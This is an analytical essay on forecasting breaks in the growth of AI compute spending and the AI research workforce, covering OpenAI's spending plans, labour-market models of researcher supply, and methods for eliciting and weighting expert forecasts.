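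Chipmakers' plans are an unreliable guide to how much they will sell. Altman warned in November 2026 that several chipmakers were counting on orders from the same few customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A forecaster who adds up the suppliers' expansion plans may therefore count the same demand twice.

Shortages of power and buildings have so far mostly delayed computing capacity rather than prevented it. Broadcom, which is helping OpenAI make its first in-house chip, told investors that land, electricity and finished buildings would determine when the capacity comes online. Oracle has contracted to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts, most of which is still under development. Microsoft lowered its investment plan for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to other companies delivering capacity late. The cut is 3% of one company's budget, and Microsoft will presumably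 spend the money in 2027 instead.

### Votes, export controls and laws

Political opposition to data centres grew in 2026. The research group Data Center Watch counted at least 45 projects, worth $68 billion, that local opposition disrupted in the second quarter (*OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres*, a Bloomberg story in The Business Times, November). In the November elections, voters across the United States sided against data centres, and the governor-elect of Texas called for an immediate moratorium. The results could expose half of the country's planned AI data centres to stricter local scrutiny. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, accepted that some of the company's projects might be late.

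The $68 billion is hard to compare with yearly investment, since "disrupted" includes projects that were only delayed, and spending on a large project is spread over several years. Companies can also move a project to another county or country, which delays it somewhat. A Texas moratorium would matter more than most local votes because so many of the planned sites, including OpenAI's, are there. If other large states followed one after another, the blocked share would rise each year and growth would slow. A single round of bans would mostly shift the same growth to a later date.

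Export controls mainly change which country gets the chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and has revised the rules several times. As long as Nvidia can meet only 70% of demand, it can sell the chips barred from China to other customers, so the world total hardly changes. The controls would reduce the total if demand outside China fell below supply. They could cause a true break in the trend for China's capacity, and the size of that break would depend on how fast Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers expand.

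Laws to slow frontier AI could affect compute differently depending on what they restrict. A waiting period between models would delay training runs without reducing chip purchases much, since companies also use chips for experiments and for serving customers. A cap on the size of training runs would immediately stop the largest runs from growing, but total compute could keep growing for years. Only a limit on building data centres or making chips would directly restrict total compute. All three could also reduce compute indirectly by lowering the returns that investors expect, which is how GATE would represent them. The date of a law is harder to forecast than a factory's opening date, so a forecaster would do better to give the law a probability in each year than to build it into the central path.

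### What OpenAI planned to spend

A company's plans can reflect all these limits in one set of numbers, because the company has talked to its lenders and suppliers. Whitfill and colleagues forecast a slowdown starting in about 2028. They derived it from OpenAI's 2025 plans, as the news site The Information reported them, and assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving as they had since 2018.

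OpenAI has revised those plans several times. In February 2026, a few months after Altman had spoken of commitments worth $1.4 trillion, the company gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute up to 2030 (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030*). The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives an internal figure from about the same time of $665 billion for training and running models. In July, Quartz (2026) reported a new projection of about $750 billion.

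Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion. Stan warns that this figure covers "computing power and infrastructure" and may include more than the earlier ones. OpenAI also had a reason to look like a large customer, because it prepared the presentation for a computing deal. The investment firm Bernstein added up the contracts that OpenAI has disclosed and got $614 billion, according to Yang (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews.

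These totals imply similar growth rates, though they seem far apart. The right-hand column shows how fast yearly spending would have to grow after 2026 to reach each total by 2030, starting from the $50 billion that OpenAI committed for 2026.

| Figure | Total to 2030 | Growth in spending a year |
|---|---|---|
| Target given to investors, February 2026 | $600 billion | 1.45x |
| Internal forecast, early 2026 | $665 billion | 1.50x |
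| Projection, July 2026 | $750 billion | 1.57x |
| Presentation, July 2026 | $856 billion | 1.64x |
| Bernstein's sum of contracts, November 2026 | $614 billion | 1.46x |

OpenAI's compute spending roughly tripled in 2026, so even the largest total implies much slower average growth from 2027 to 2030. Multiplying spending growth by 1.4 to account for cheaper hardware gives growth of 2.0x to 2.3x a year in operations. Raising the total by 43%, from $600 billion to $856 billion, adds only 0.19 to the annual growth rate of spending, because the extra money is spread over several years of compounding growth.

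Some yearly figures from early 2026 show when the slowdown would come, which the totals do not. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027, and Digital Today, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives a figure of $121 billion for AI research compute in 2028. The forecast for training through 2030 was nearly $440 billion. If these figures cover the same kind of spending, at most $222 billion remains for 2029 and 2030, or $111 billion a year. Spending would then double in 2027, nearly double in 2028 and stop growing, which is the same break after 2028 that Whitfill and colleagues found in the older plan. No yearly breakdown of the July figures is public, so the extra money may have moved the break to a later year or only raised spending before it.

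Bernstein's figures have a similar shape for a different reason. Yearly spending under OpenAI's signed contracts peaks at $184 billion in 2031 and then falls because OpenAI has not yet signed the contracts for later years. Actual spending could be higher if OpenAI signs more contracts, or lower if data centres open late, since the figures assume that every one opens on time.

OpenAI's forecasts of its cash burn, the amount by which its spending exceeds its income, show how quickly such plans go out of date. In early 2025 the company expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026. By the third quarter of 2025 it expected $17 billion, and in early 2026, $25 billion. In December 2026, CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) put the figure at $45 billion. Each revision meant more spending than the previous plan had allowed for, so a forecaster who trusted the plan would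 have predicted too little compute.

A shortage of cash could reverse that pattern. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), was on track to use it up by 2028. Its plan to spend $856 billion assumed that yearly revenue would grow from $36 billion to $350 billion by 2030. If revenue falls well short, OpenAI will have to ask investors for much more money in 2027 or 2028, and their answer will largely determine whether its spending slows then.

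## Deriving the break from its causes: researchers

Training a researcher takes longer than building most data centres. A doctorate lasts about five years, so most of the people who will finish one by 2030 have already started, and a forecaster can count them. The other ways into research are much quicker, but they depend on pay, visa rules and hiring plans, which can change within months.

### The workforce as a stock

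Labour economists start from an identity:

researchers next year = researchers this year − leavers + graduates + immigrants + people who retrain

Dividing by this year's number gives the growth rate:

growth = (graduates + immigrants + people who retrain) / researchers this year − share who leave

Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers and 5% of them leave every year. Each year 100 graduates, 50 immigrants and 50 retrained engineers join, so the country has 1,150 researchers after one year. The table compares this path with three policies that each eventually add 100 more people a year. Doubling PhD admissions now adds the first extra researchers in year 5, if every student finishes on time and takes a research job. A two-year retraining programme adds them from year 2, and extra visas add them from year 1.

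| Year | No change | More PhD places | More retraining | More visas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 | 1,150 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 1,293 | 1,293 | 1,393 | 1,488 |
| 3 | 1,428 | 1,428 | 1,623 | 1,713 |
| 4 | 1,556 | 1,556 | 1,842 | 1,927 |
| 5 | 1,679 | 1,779 | 2,050 | 2,131 |
| 6 | 1,795 | 1,990 | 2,247 | 2,325 |

After four years, the extra PhD places have added nobody, while the extra visas have added 371 researchers.

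Even on the path with no change, growth slows from 15% in the first year to 7% in the sixth, because 200 newcomers a year are a shrinking share of a growing workforce. Extending the first year's growth rate would give 2,313 researchers in year 6 instead of 1,795. A workforce can grow at a constant rate only if the number of newcomers grows at that rate too.

Training time can also change. Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003), in *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, found that the average time from a first degree to a PhD in the life sciences had lengthened by two years since 1970. While courses are getting longer, fewer people graduate each year than one would expect from admissions.

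### How students respond to pay

The number of graduates depends on how many students enrolled years earlier, which depends partly on pay. In *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976), the economist Richard Freeman used a model of the supply of engineers in which students choose a field based on its current pay, although they will not reach the job market for years.

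In an invented example, graduates' pay, in thousands of dollars, is 180 minus the number of people graduating that year, and the number of students who enrol is 0.8 times current pay. The market is in balance with 80 graduates earning $100,000 each. Then employers need more engineers, and pay becomes 225 minus the number of graduates. The 80 people graduating that year earn $145,000, which attracts 116 new students. When those students graduate four years later, their larger number lowers pay to $109,000, and only 87 students enrol. The number of graduates, at four-year intervals, goes 80, 116, 87, 110, 92 and eventually settles at 100. A forecaster who extended the rise from 80 to 116 would wrongly predict another rise.

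Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, argued that students look further ahead than that. Their model has four parts:

1. Engineers' pay depends on how many engineers there are and on demand, for example from research spending.
2. The number of new students depends on the lifetime pay they expect, on how attractive other professions are, and on the previous year's intake.
3. The number of engineers follows the stock identity.
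4. Students form their expectations of lifetime pay by forecasting the market they will enter.

Ryoo and Rosen fitted the model to American data and found that enrolment was "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects. The version with forward-looking students fitted reasonably well. In that version, having many students already in engineering schools discourages others from enrolling, because they expect a crowded market when they graduate. In the invented example, if students foresaw one another's choices, 100 would enrol immediately and there would be no cycle.

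The two models agree that more students enrol when prospects improve, but the timing depends on which model is closer to the truth. The evidence is thinner for PhDs. Ryoo and Rosen studied engineers, who mostly needed a four-year degree. At a workshop on forecasting the supply of doctoral scientists, participants said that PhD students have to look much further ahead and that turning points show up in the data only years later. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, a chapter of the workshop's report, adds that the model leaves out immigration. It also leaves out postdoctoral researchers, who hold temporary research posts after a PhD and whom employers can hire at once when demand rises. More than 80% of new PhDs in the biological sciences took such posts.

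Immigration shortens the cycle and makes pay change less. In an appendix published in 2018, the National Academies noted that, since the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, the number of engineers can adjust within about a year.

### The shortage that did not come

The best-known American forecast of scientist numbers treated supply and demand as separate, and it failed badly. Peter House, an analyst at the National Science Foundation (NSF), produced it from 1985 on, according to *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* (Mervis, 1991). The college-age population was about to shrink, and House projected supply by assuming that 4% to 5% of it would take science and engineering degrees, as in the past. He set future demand at the number of people who had graduated in 1984–86, a record high. Over two decades, the difference added up to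 a shortage of 675,000 graduates, or about 34,000 a year.

House therefore had no independent estimate of demand. The figure still spread widely, and Congress cited it in a 1990 law to justify more spending on science education. House and a colleague wrote in a book that the figure had helped justify President Reagan's proposal to double the NSF's budget.

In April 1992, experts told a congressional subcommittee that the predicted shortage "has never materialized" and that many fields had a surplus, as West (1992) reported in *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed*. House replied that the study described a hypothetical situation and had never been a forecast of actual supply and demand.

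The NSF and others had also predicted a shortage of PhDs in the 1990s. Instead, more new PhDs finished without a definite job, and the number of postdoctoral researchers grew rapidly. Butz and colleagues found that unemployment among chemists and among recent PhDs in mathematics and biomedicine rose or levelled off during the decade, while national unemployment fell substantially. They warned that their data were patchy.

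The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000), the workshop's report, gives two reasons the forecasts were wrong. The forecasters did not foresee a recession, the end of the Cold War and the resulting cuts to defence research, or a law that kept older professors in their jobs by abolishing mandatory retirement. They also left out the ways a labour market corrects a shortage: pay rises, immigrants arrive, people move in from other fields, and employers accept different qualifications.

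Better population data would not have prevented any of these mistakes. George Johnson, an economist who wrote a paper for the workshop, counted at least ten outside variables that drive such markets. Only two or three, mostly the age structure of the population, can be predicted well 20 years ahead. House based the forecast on the most predictable cause, but it turned out not to be the most important.

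A forecast of a shortage can also create a surplus. President Bush's science adviser, Allan Bromley, worried that good students would see the numbers and crowd into the fields with predicted shortages. That would produce the cobweb cycle even among students who look ahead, because they would all rely on the same wrong forecast.

The workshop's committee recommended that the NSF stop producing or sponsoring official forecasts and concentrate on collecting data. Where officials needed forecasts for their own use, the committee advised against "gap" models like House's, which project supply and demand separately and leave out how people respond. It wanted forecasters to update their work regularly, show the whole range of outcomes and distinguish predictions from "what if" calculations, such as estimating the effect of a rise in research funding.

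The National Academies' *Summary and Recommendations*, the report's closing chapter, does not treat economists' models as automatically better. It notes that they often assume a quick adjustment without showing what produces it. Researchers have to measure how quickly a market adjusts. One measurement discussed at the workshop suggests that many people move between fields. Only about a third of people in computer science jobs had a degree in the subject, and 53.5% of people with a bachelor's degree in it worked in something else. The figures cover bachelor's degrees, and PhDs probably move less. Even so, a forecaster who counts only computer science doctorates may miss much of the inflow into AI research.

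### When money raises pay instead of numbers

The identity for compute purchases has a counterpart for people:

spending on researchers = number of researchers × average pay

If spending on researchers doubles and their average pay rises by 40%, their number grows only about 1.4x. The number of researchers therefore grows more slowly than spending on them, while compute grows faster than spending on it because it keeps getting cheaper.

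Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American wage data to measure this effect. Government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research such spending buys may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, a programme that seemed to produce 10% more research would produce about 7% more.

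Goolsbee describes the supply of scientists as quite inelastic, while Ryoo and Rosen find that students respond strongly to career prospects. Both can be right, because new students take years to qualify. Until they do, a sudden increase in funding mostly raises the pay of people who already have the skills.

Pay at the leading AI companies is what one would expect in such a market. OpenAI's British arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* (2026), a French article on Anthropic's stock market filing, gives a cost of about $322,000 per employee for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

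Roughly two thirds of Anthropic's figure is the accounting value of shares. Share awards can become more expensive simply because investors value the company more highly, even if no one is bidding for scarce staff, so these numbers are weaker evidence of scarcity than they look. The reported offers are more direct evidence. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's best people signing bonuses of up to $100 million, though he runs a rival company and is not a neutral source.

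### Staff at the AI companies

Employee counts at AI companies have grown much faster than the number of graduates. Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, estimated growth rates for three companies and, "recklessly" in his words, extended them into the future. He stopped at 2047 because AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds of human-level AI by then.

| Company | Staff in 2025 | Growth a year | July 2027 | July 2033 | July 2047 |
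|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7,400 | 2.0x | 26,000 | 1.8 million | 32 billion |
| Anthropic | 2,300 | 2.4x | 11,000 | 2.4 million | 600 billion |
| Google DeepMind | 6,700 | 1.4x | 11,000 | 80,000 | 8 million |

If the trend continued, OpenAI would have about four times as many employees in 2047 as there are people alive today. Heninger calls the 2047 numbers ridiculous and uses them to show that the trend has to break before then. He finds the 2033 numbers large but "not completely absurd", since Walmart and Amazon each employ well over a million people. He does not expect a hard limit on hiring before 2033.

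Most of Heninger's counts come from market research firms, which do not always explain their methods. He compared them with a database that Epoch AI built from press reports. For OpenAI, the two sets of counts were similar until the end of 2023, but after that the press counts were about half as high. Based on the press counts, OpenAI grew 1.7x a year and Anthropic 3x.

Newer figures favour the press counts for OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026* (2026) gives about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and a plan for about 8,000 by the end of the year. The Information counted 770 in late 2023, so headcount grew about 2.1x a year in between, and the plan would continue that pace. At that rate, OpenAI would have had about 3,100 employees in September 2025, less than half of Heninger's 7,400. His growth rate of 2.0x was nearly right, but the error in his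 starting level carries through to every later date, so his forecast of 26,000 for 2027 is probably more than double what it should be, even if the growth rate holds.

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the company filing reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). That is growth of 2.7x a year. Extending Heninger's figures by one year gives about 5,500 employees. In the two years to the end of 2024, Anthropic grew from 85 to 940 employees, or 3.3x a year, so its growth has slowed a little, as one would expect of a company that started so small.

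Total headcount overstates the growth in researchers, however. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* (2026) reports a study by Anthropic's own institute that found technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce in a year, because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. If total staff grew 2.7x in that year, technical staff grew about 2.5x. Many technical staff are software engineers, not researchers.

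### Hiring from one another

A company can double its research staff while the field hardly grows. Suppose three companies have 100, 300 and 600 researchers, and the smallest doubles by hiring 70 people from the other two and 30 new graduates. If nobody replaces the 70, the company has grown 2x and the field 1.03x. Adding up the growth rates of the expanding companies would greatly overstate growth in the supply of researchers.

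Much of the hiring at the top of the industry moves people from one AI company to another. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles, found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and that the ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly eleven to one. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* (2025) reports SignalFire's finding that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 67% at OpenAI.

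SignalFire's numbers are not enough to work out the size of these flows. SignalFire also found, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*, that Anthropic hired 2.68 engineers for each one it lost. If 80% of staff stay for two years, about 11% leave each year, and hiring 2.68 people for each departure would grow the company by only 18% a year. Anthropic was more than doubling, so the ratio must cover only some of its hires or an unusual period.

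A company that grows faster than its field needs a growing share of the people in it, just as training runs that grow faster than the world's computing capacity need a growing share of that capacity. Anthropic has about 3,000 technical employees. At 2.5x a year, it would have about 220,000 by the middle of 2031, which is as many as there are AI authors and inventors in the United States today, by the count that the Stanford AI Index uses. If it hired only such people, its growth would have to slow well before then. If it can retrain ordinary software engineers, the pool is far larger. Heninger puts employment in the American technology industry at 6.4 million, which is why he sees no hard limit before 2033. How much the trend has to slow, and when, therefore depends largely on how easily people can move into AI work.

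Demand for researchers may slow first. In an April 2026 survey, around a third of Anthropic's machine learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI (NDTV, *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic*, 2026), though technical hiring still grew overall.

### New people entering the field

The safest break to forecast is in American doctorates. In the fixed group of departments that the Computing Research Association follows, new PhD enrolment fell 16% between its peak in 2021 and 2025. If students take about five years and drop out at the usual rate, then around 2030, after years of growth, the number of new computer science doctorates will be about 16% below its peak. The decline looks likely to last at least as long as a typical plan, because students who start in 2027 will not graduate until about 2032. It is also modest, since in the invented country 16% fewer graduates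 would lower first-year growth from 15% to 13.4%.

Companies are also hiring fewer beginners. Shibu's *AI Is Dramatically Decreasing Entry-Level Hiring at Big Tech Companies* reports SignalFire's finding that new graduates made up 7% of hires at large technology companies in 2024, less than half the share in 2019. Anthropic's study found that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of its technical hires. SignalFire's head of research thinks AI is a significant reason, and if that is right, beginners' jobs are unlikely to come back while AI systems keep improving at routine coding. The effect on the supply of experienced researchers would take years to appear, because people who cannot get a first job in 2026 will not be among the candidates with five years' experience in 2031.

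Migration can change much faster, and governments can reverse the rules on it. The Stanford AI Index found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. If immigration to the invented country fell by as much, first-year growth would drop from 15% to about 10.6%. The main American visa for skilled workers, the H-1B, is capped at 85,000 a year for most employers. In September 2025 President Trump added a fee of $100,000 for many new applicants from abroad, initially for one year. The fee is small compared with what the leading AI companies pay their staff, but it is more than a year's salary for most postdoctoral researchers, so it mainly affects universities and young companies.

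Most of this changes where researchers work rather than how many there are in the world, though those who stay at home may have less computing power. The think tank MacroPolo sampled top researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The share who had taken their first degree in China rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022, and the share working there rose from 11% to 28%. The conference was also growing, so these shares do not show how fast China's numbers grew. Countries build university departments over many years and do not close them quickly, so China's larger share will probably last, whatever happens to American visas.

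The AI safety field, which works on preventing harm from advanced AI, shows how quickly a small research area can grow by retraining people. Stephen McAleese estimated on LessWrong that it had about 400 full-time people in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, or growth of 1.4x a year, though part of the increase may come from a more thorough count. Programmes that last a few months, such as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, bring in people who already have technical training. Some of them would otherwise have done other AI research, so part of the field's growth is a transfer from the rest of the profession. The growth could also slow as quickly as it began, because it depends on continued funding for training places and for jobs afterwards.

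## The case for expert judgement

Donors and the people who run AI safety training programmes have some idea whether donors will keep funding the training, which forecasters cannot learn from past headcounts. Past data on compute also lack relevant information. A chip order that a company placed last month does not yet appear in sales figures, and a law capping the size of training runs would have no precedent in the data. Part of the jump in recorded chip sales in early 2024 came from Epoch AI adding three companies to its series, and a forecaster who knows this will not expect another jump of that kind.

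Such facts matter most when the record is short and the growth rate is likely to change. A forecast can include them only if someone knows them and can estimate their effect.

The other approaches also depend on judgement. Epoch AI's growth rate after the kink depended on its decision to leave out the AlphaGo systems, and Edelman and Ho's date for OpenAI's trillion dollars of compute depended on their lead time rule. Supporters of expert elicitation want several people to make such choices openly, in a form others can check afterwards.

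### Asking about the range, the date and the size

An expert who forecasts that chip sales will grow 2.5x in 2028 may think growth outside 2.3x to 2.7x is very unlikely, or may consider anything from 1.2x to 4x possible. Interviewers therefore ask for quantiles, such as the 5th percentile, which the expert thinks the outcome has a 5% chance of falling below, and the 95th, which they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Many interviewers ask for the ends of the range before the middle, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

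Ranges that reflect forecasters' real uncertainty can be very wide. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* is about the largest AI training run. For one date, the median forecast was about 6 million petaFLOPS-days, or 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the middle half of the distribution spanned a factor of 45.

A single answer can also hide a break. Take an expert who sees a 40% chance that growth will fall to 1.3x a year and otherwise expects 2.5x. The median of those beliefs is 2.5x and the mean is about 2.0x, so two experts with identical views could give different answers, and neither answer would reveal the possible break. Separate questions avoid this:

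1. Will chip sales in any four quarters before the end of 2028 be less than 1.8 times those of the four quarters before?
2. If so, when will that first happen?
3. How fast will sales grow in the two years after that?

In *Incorporating external factors into time series forecasts*, De Baets and Harvey also classify the properties of an outside event separately from the characteristics of its effect on the series.

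Small differences in wording can change what an answer means. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of AI experts run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute. One question asked panel members to predict what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios for AI progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the institute was wrong to treat the answers as probabilities, because an expert can be certain that 60% of the panel will choose a scenario without believing that the scenario has a 60% chance of happening.

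An expert can forecast growth both with and without an event such as a new law. For example, an expert might give a Texas moratorium on data centres a 20% chance, and expect American capacity to grow 1.8x in the year after a moratorium and 2.5x without one. Expected growth is then 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.5, or 2.36x. If Texas does pass a moratorium, planners can switch to 1.8x the same day, without a new survey. The drawback is that nobody can check the forecast for the outcome that did not happen.

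Choosing the events also takes work. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, most of them experts, to build what it calls conditional trees. Each question in a tree is about an event that would shift the experts' view of a distant outcome, and later questions assume particular answers to earlier ones.

### Equal weights or earned weights

The simplest way to combine experts' judgements is to weight them equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known alternative, the classical model, which weights experts by their performance on test questions. The analyst asks each expert for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of ten or more quantities that the expert does not know but the analyst does, or soon will. For AI compute, these could include Nvidia's revenue next quarter or the power that a new data centre draws by a certain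 month.

If an expert's quantiles are right, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between there and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above. The model measures the departure from these shares as

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

N is the number of test questions, pᵢ are the four expected shares and sᵢ are the observed shares. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with perfect quantiles would get a D at least this large by chance.

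Of the true answers to ten questions, one falls below expert A's range, one falls above it, and four fall within it on each side of the median. D is 0.89 and the calibration score is 0.83. Expert B gives narrow ranges, and three true answers fall below them, three above, and two within them on each side of the median. D is 15 and the score is 0.002. The model multiplies each score by a measure of information, which is higher for narrower ranges, and drops experts whose calibration is below a cutoff. Even if B's ranges were five times as informative as A's, B would get only about 1% of A's weight.

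In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke compared performance-based weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies. They used some of the test questions to set the performance-based weights and the rest to test both kinds. The performance-based weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies on an index that combines calibration and information. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, since they were somewhat less well calibrated than equal weights. Cooke was testing his own method, though the data came from studies done for other purposes.

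It is hard to find good questions for testing how well experts forecast a change in trend. An expert may forecast Nvidia's next quarter very well but have no idea when investors will lose patience. A few test questions are also a poor measure of skill, because one lucky answer can greatly change the weight each expert gets.

When experts disagree, the analyst should average their probabilities rather than their quantiles. If half the panel is sure of 2.5x and half is sure of 1.5x, averaging the quantiles gives a confident forecast of 2x, which no expert believes, while averaging the probabilities keeps both possibilities. The two methods can give very different results in practice. *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* (Bazir) reports that disagreement among experts accounts for 51% of the variance in the panel's forecasts.

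### When people adjust a statistical forecast

Experts can start from a statistical forecast and adjust it only for what the formula leaves out. Companies have done this with sales forecasts for decades, so there is evidence on how well it works.

Goodwin and Fildes (1999), in *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, ran an experiment with time series that followed a regular pattern except when disturbed by an event such as a sales promotion. They varied the complexity of the pattern, the amount of noise, how well a cue predicted the event's effect, and whether participants saw a statistical forecast. The statistical forecast improved participants' judgement under some conditions, but participants used it badly, changing it when it was highly reliable and ignoring it when it would have been an ideal starting point for an adjustment.

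A later experiment, *Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations*, also used promotions. Participants' forecasts were too low during promotions and too high in normal periods. Seeing a statistical forecast did not reduce these biases, though it made the forecasts less scattered. A compute forecaster with the same biases would underestimate the effect of a chip shortage and expect a little of that effect in ordinary quarters.

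The largest body of evidence comes from real companies. In 2009 Fildes, Goodwin and two colleagues published an analysis of more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, whose planners routinely adjusted the output of forecasting software. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments helped more than small ones, which often made the forecast worse. Planners probably made large adjustments when they had definite news, such as a lost customer, and small ones when they felt they ought to do something. Upward adjustments helped much less often than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that the planners were too optimistic.

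Fildes and Goodwin's *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* draws on research in four large companies. It concludes that planners adjust forecasts too much and recommends ways to make sure each adjustment is worth making.

These results suggest that forecasters of compute should adjust the baseline only when they have specific evidence of a large effect. The effect of OpenAI's planned slowdown is within the ordinary error of a two-year forecast, so it doesn't justify an adjustment. Evidence that investors were about to cut annual growth in chip sales from 2.5x to 1.5x would justify one, since it would lower that forecast by a factor of 2.8. The analogy with sales planning is limited, because sales planners see their errors within weeks and can learn from them, while forecasters of five-year compute growth get almost no feedback.

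### The largest training run in the 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months answering forecasting questions about threats to humanity. Eighty were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, and 89 were experts. One question was how much would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Participants discussed their reasons in teams and gave quantiles, so the elicitation followed much of the advice above.

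Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with the inputs to a model Epoch AI used to estimate when AI would transform the economy. For growth, Epoch's range is an 80% interval, and the tournament's range runs from the median 5th percentile forecast to the median 95th percentile forecast.

| | Epoch AI, 2023 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
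| Cost of the largest run | $60 million (in 2023) | $35 million (in 2024) | $60 million (in 2024) |
| Growth in that cost a year | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Model's median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

The forecasts for the cost in 2024 were low, but how low depends on how the cost is calculated. Stanford's AI Index estimated that, at cloud rental prices, the compute for GPT-4 cost $78 million and the compute for Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, cost $191 million. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 was about $40 million, counting only electricity and wear on the hardware, and the superforecasters were close by that measure.

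The growth forecasts were much further off. The superforecasters' medians imply that the cost would double about every 8.4 years and reach roughly $300 million in 2050. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. Computing power per dollar rises about 1.4x a year, so the cost of a run must have risen about 11-fold in the 28 months between the two models. Starting from the lower figure for GPT-4, Grok 4 cost about $450 million, which passed the level forecast for 2050 25 years early. Growth in spending was also the input that contributed most to the shift in the model's date from 2036 to 2065.

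The forecasters' reasons were sensible and drew on information from outside the series. Several teams noticed that the cost of the largest runs had stayed at around $10 million for years. An older extrapolation had implied a cost of $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, which no company could pay, so they knew an earlier trend had already failed. They also mentioned cost-cutting at Meta and Google. Others thought text data would run out, and one team expected that GPT-4 would "likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla", a Google DeepMind model from early 2022. GPT-4 used more than 30 times as much compute as Chinchilla.

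Most of these arguments concern limits that did not take effect within the forecast period. The flat spending that the teams took for a lasting change was also about to end. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, a month after the tournament closed. Some participants expected competition between rich companies to push spending up, but this had little effect on the medians.

Discussion did not help either. The experts' forecasts started far above the superforecasters' and fell as the teams talked, while the superforecasters' rose only a little. Recording private forecasts first and reporting them alongside the final ones would have been safer.

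The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. The group median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants, which supports weighting forecasters equally by default. But individuals did not beat a simple extrapolation of the trend, and there was no good evidence that the median did. The institute notes that many questions concerned slow-moving variables or unlikely events, which favour such simple rules. This makes the comparison with extrapolation less relevant to a series whose trend is expected to change.

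The experts underestimated AI systems' test scores, but they were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. A forecaster therefore cannot correct expert opinion simply by assuming that progress will be faster than experts expect.

### The current expert panel

LEAP's questions cover AI inputs only indirectly. In its fourth wave, at the end of 2025, panel members forecast the capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres, which draw at least 100 megawatts each. The median expert expected this capacity to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Superforecasters expected 86 gigawatts and members of the public 83.

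The median forecast implies growth of only 1.17x a year. Compute could still grow much faster, because newer chips do more work per watt and AI is taking a larger share of data centres. Even so, the forecast looks low beside company plans. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts in 2027, its added capacity will be about 18% of the worldwide increase that the median expert expected over six years. The median also lies within the International Energy Agency's projection of 62 to 108 gigawatts, so some panel members may have started from that range.

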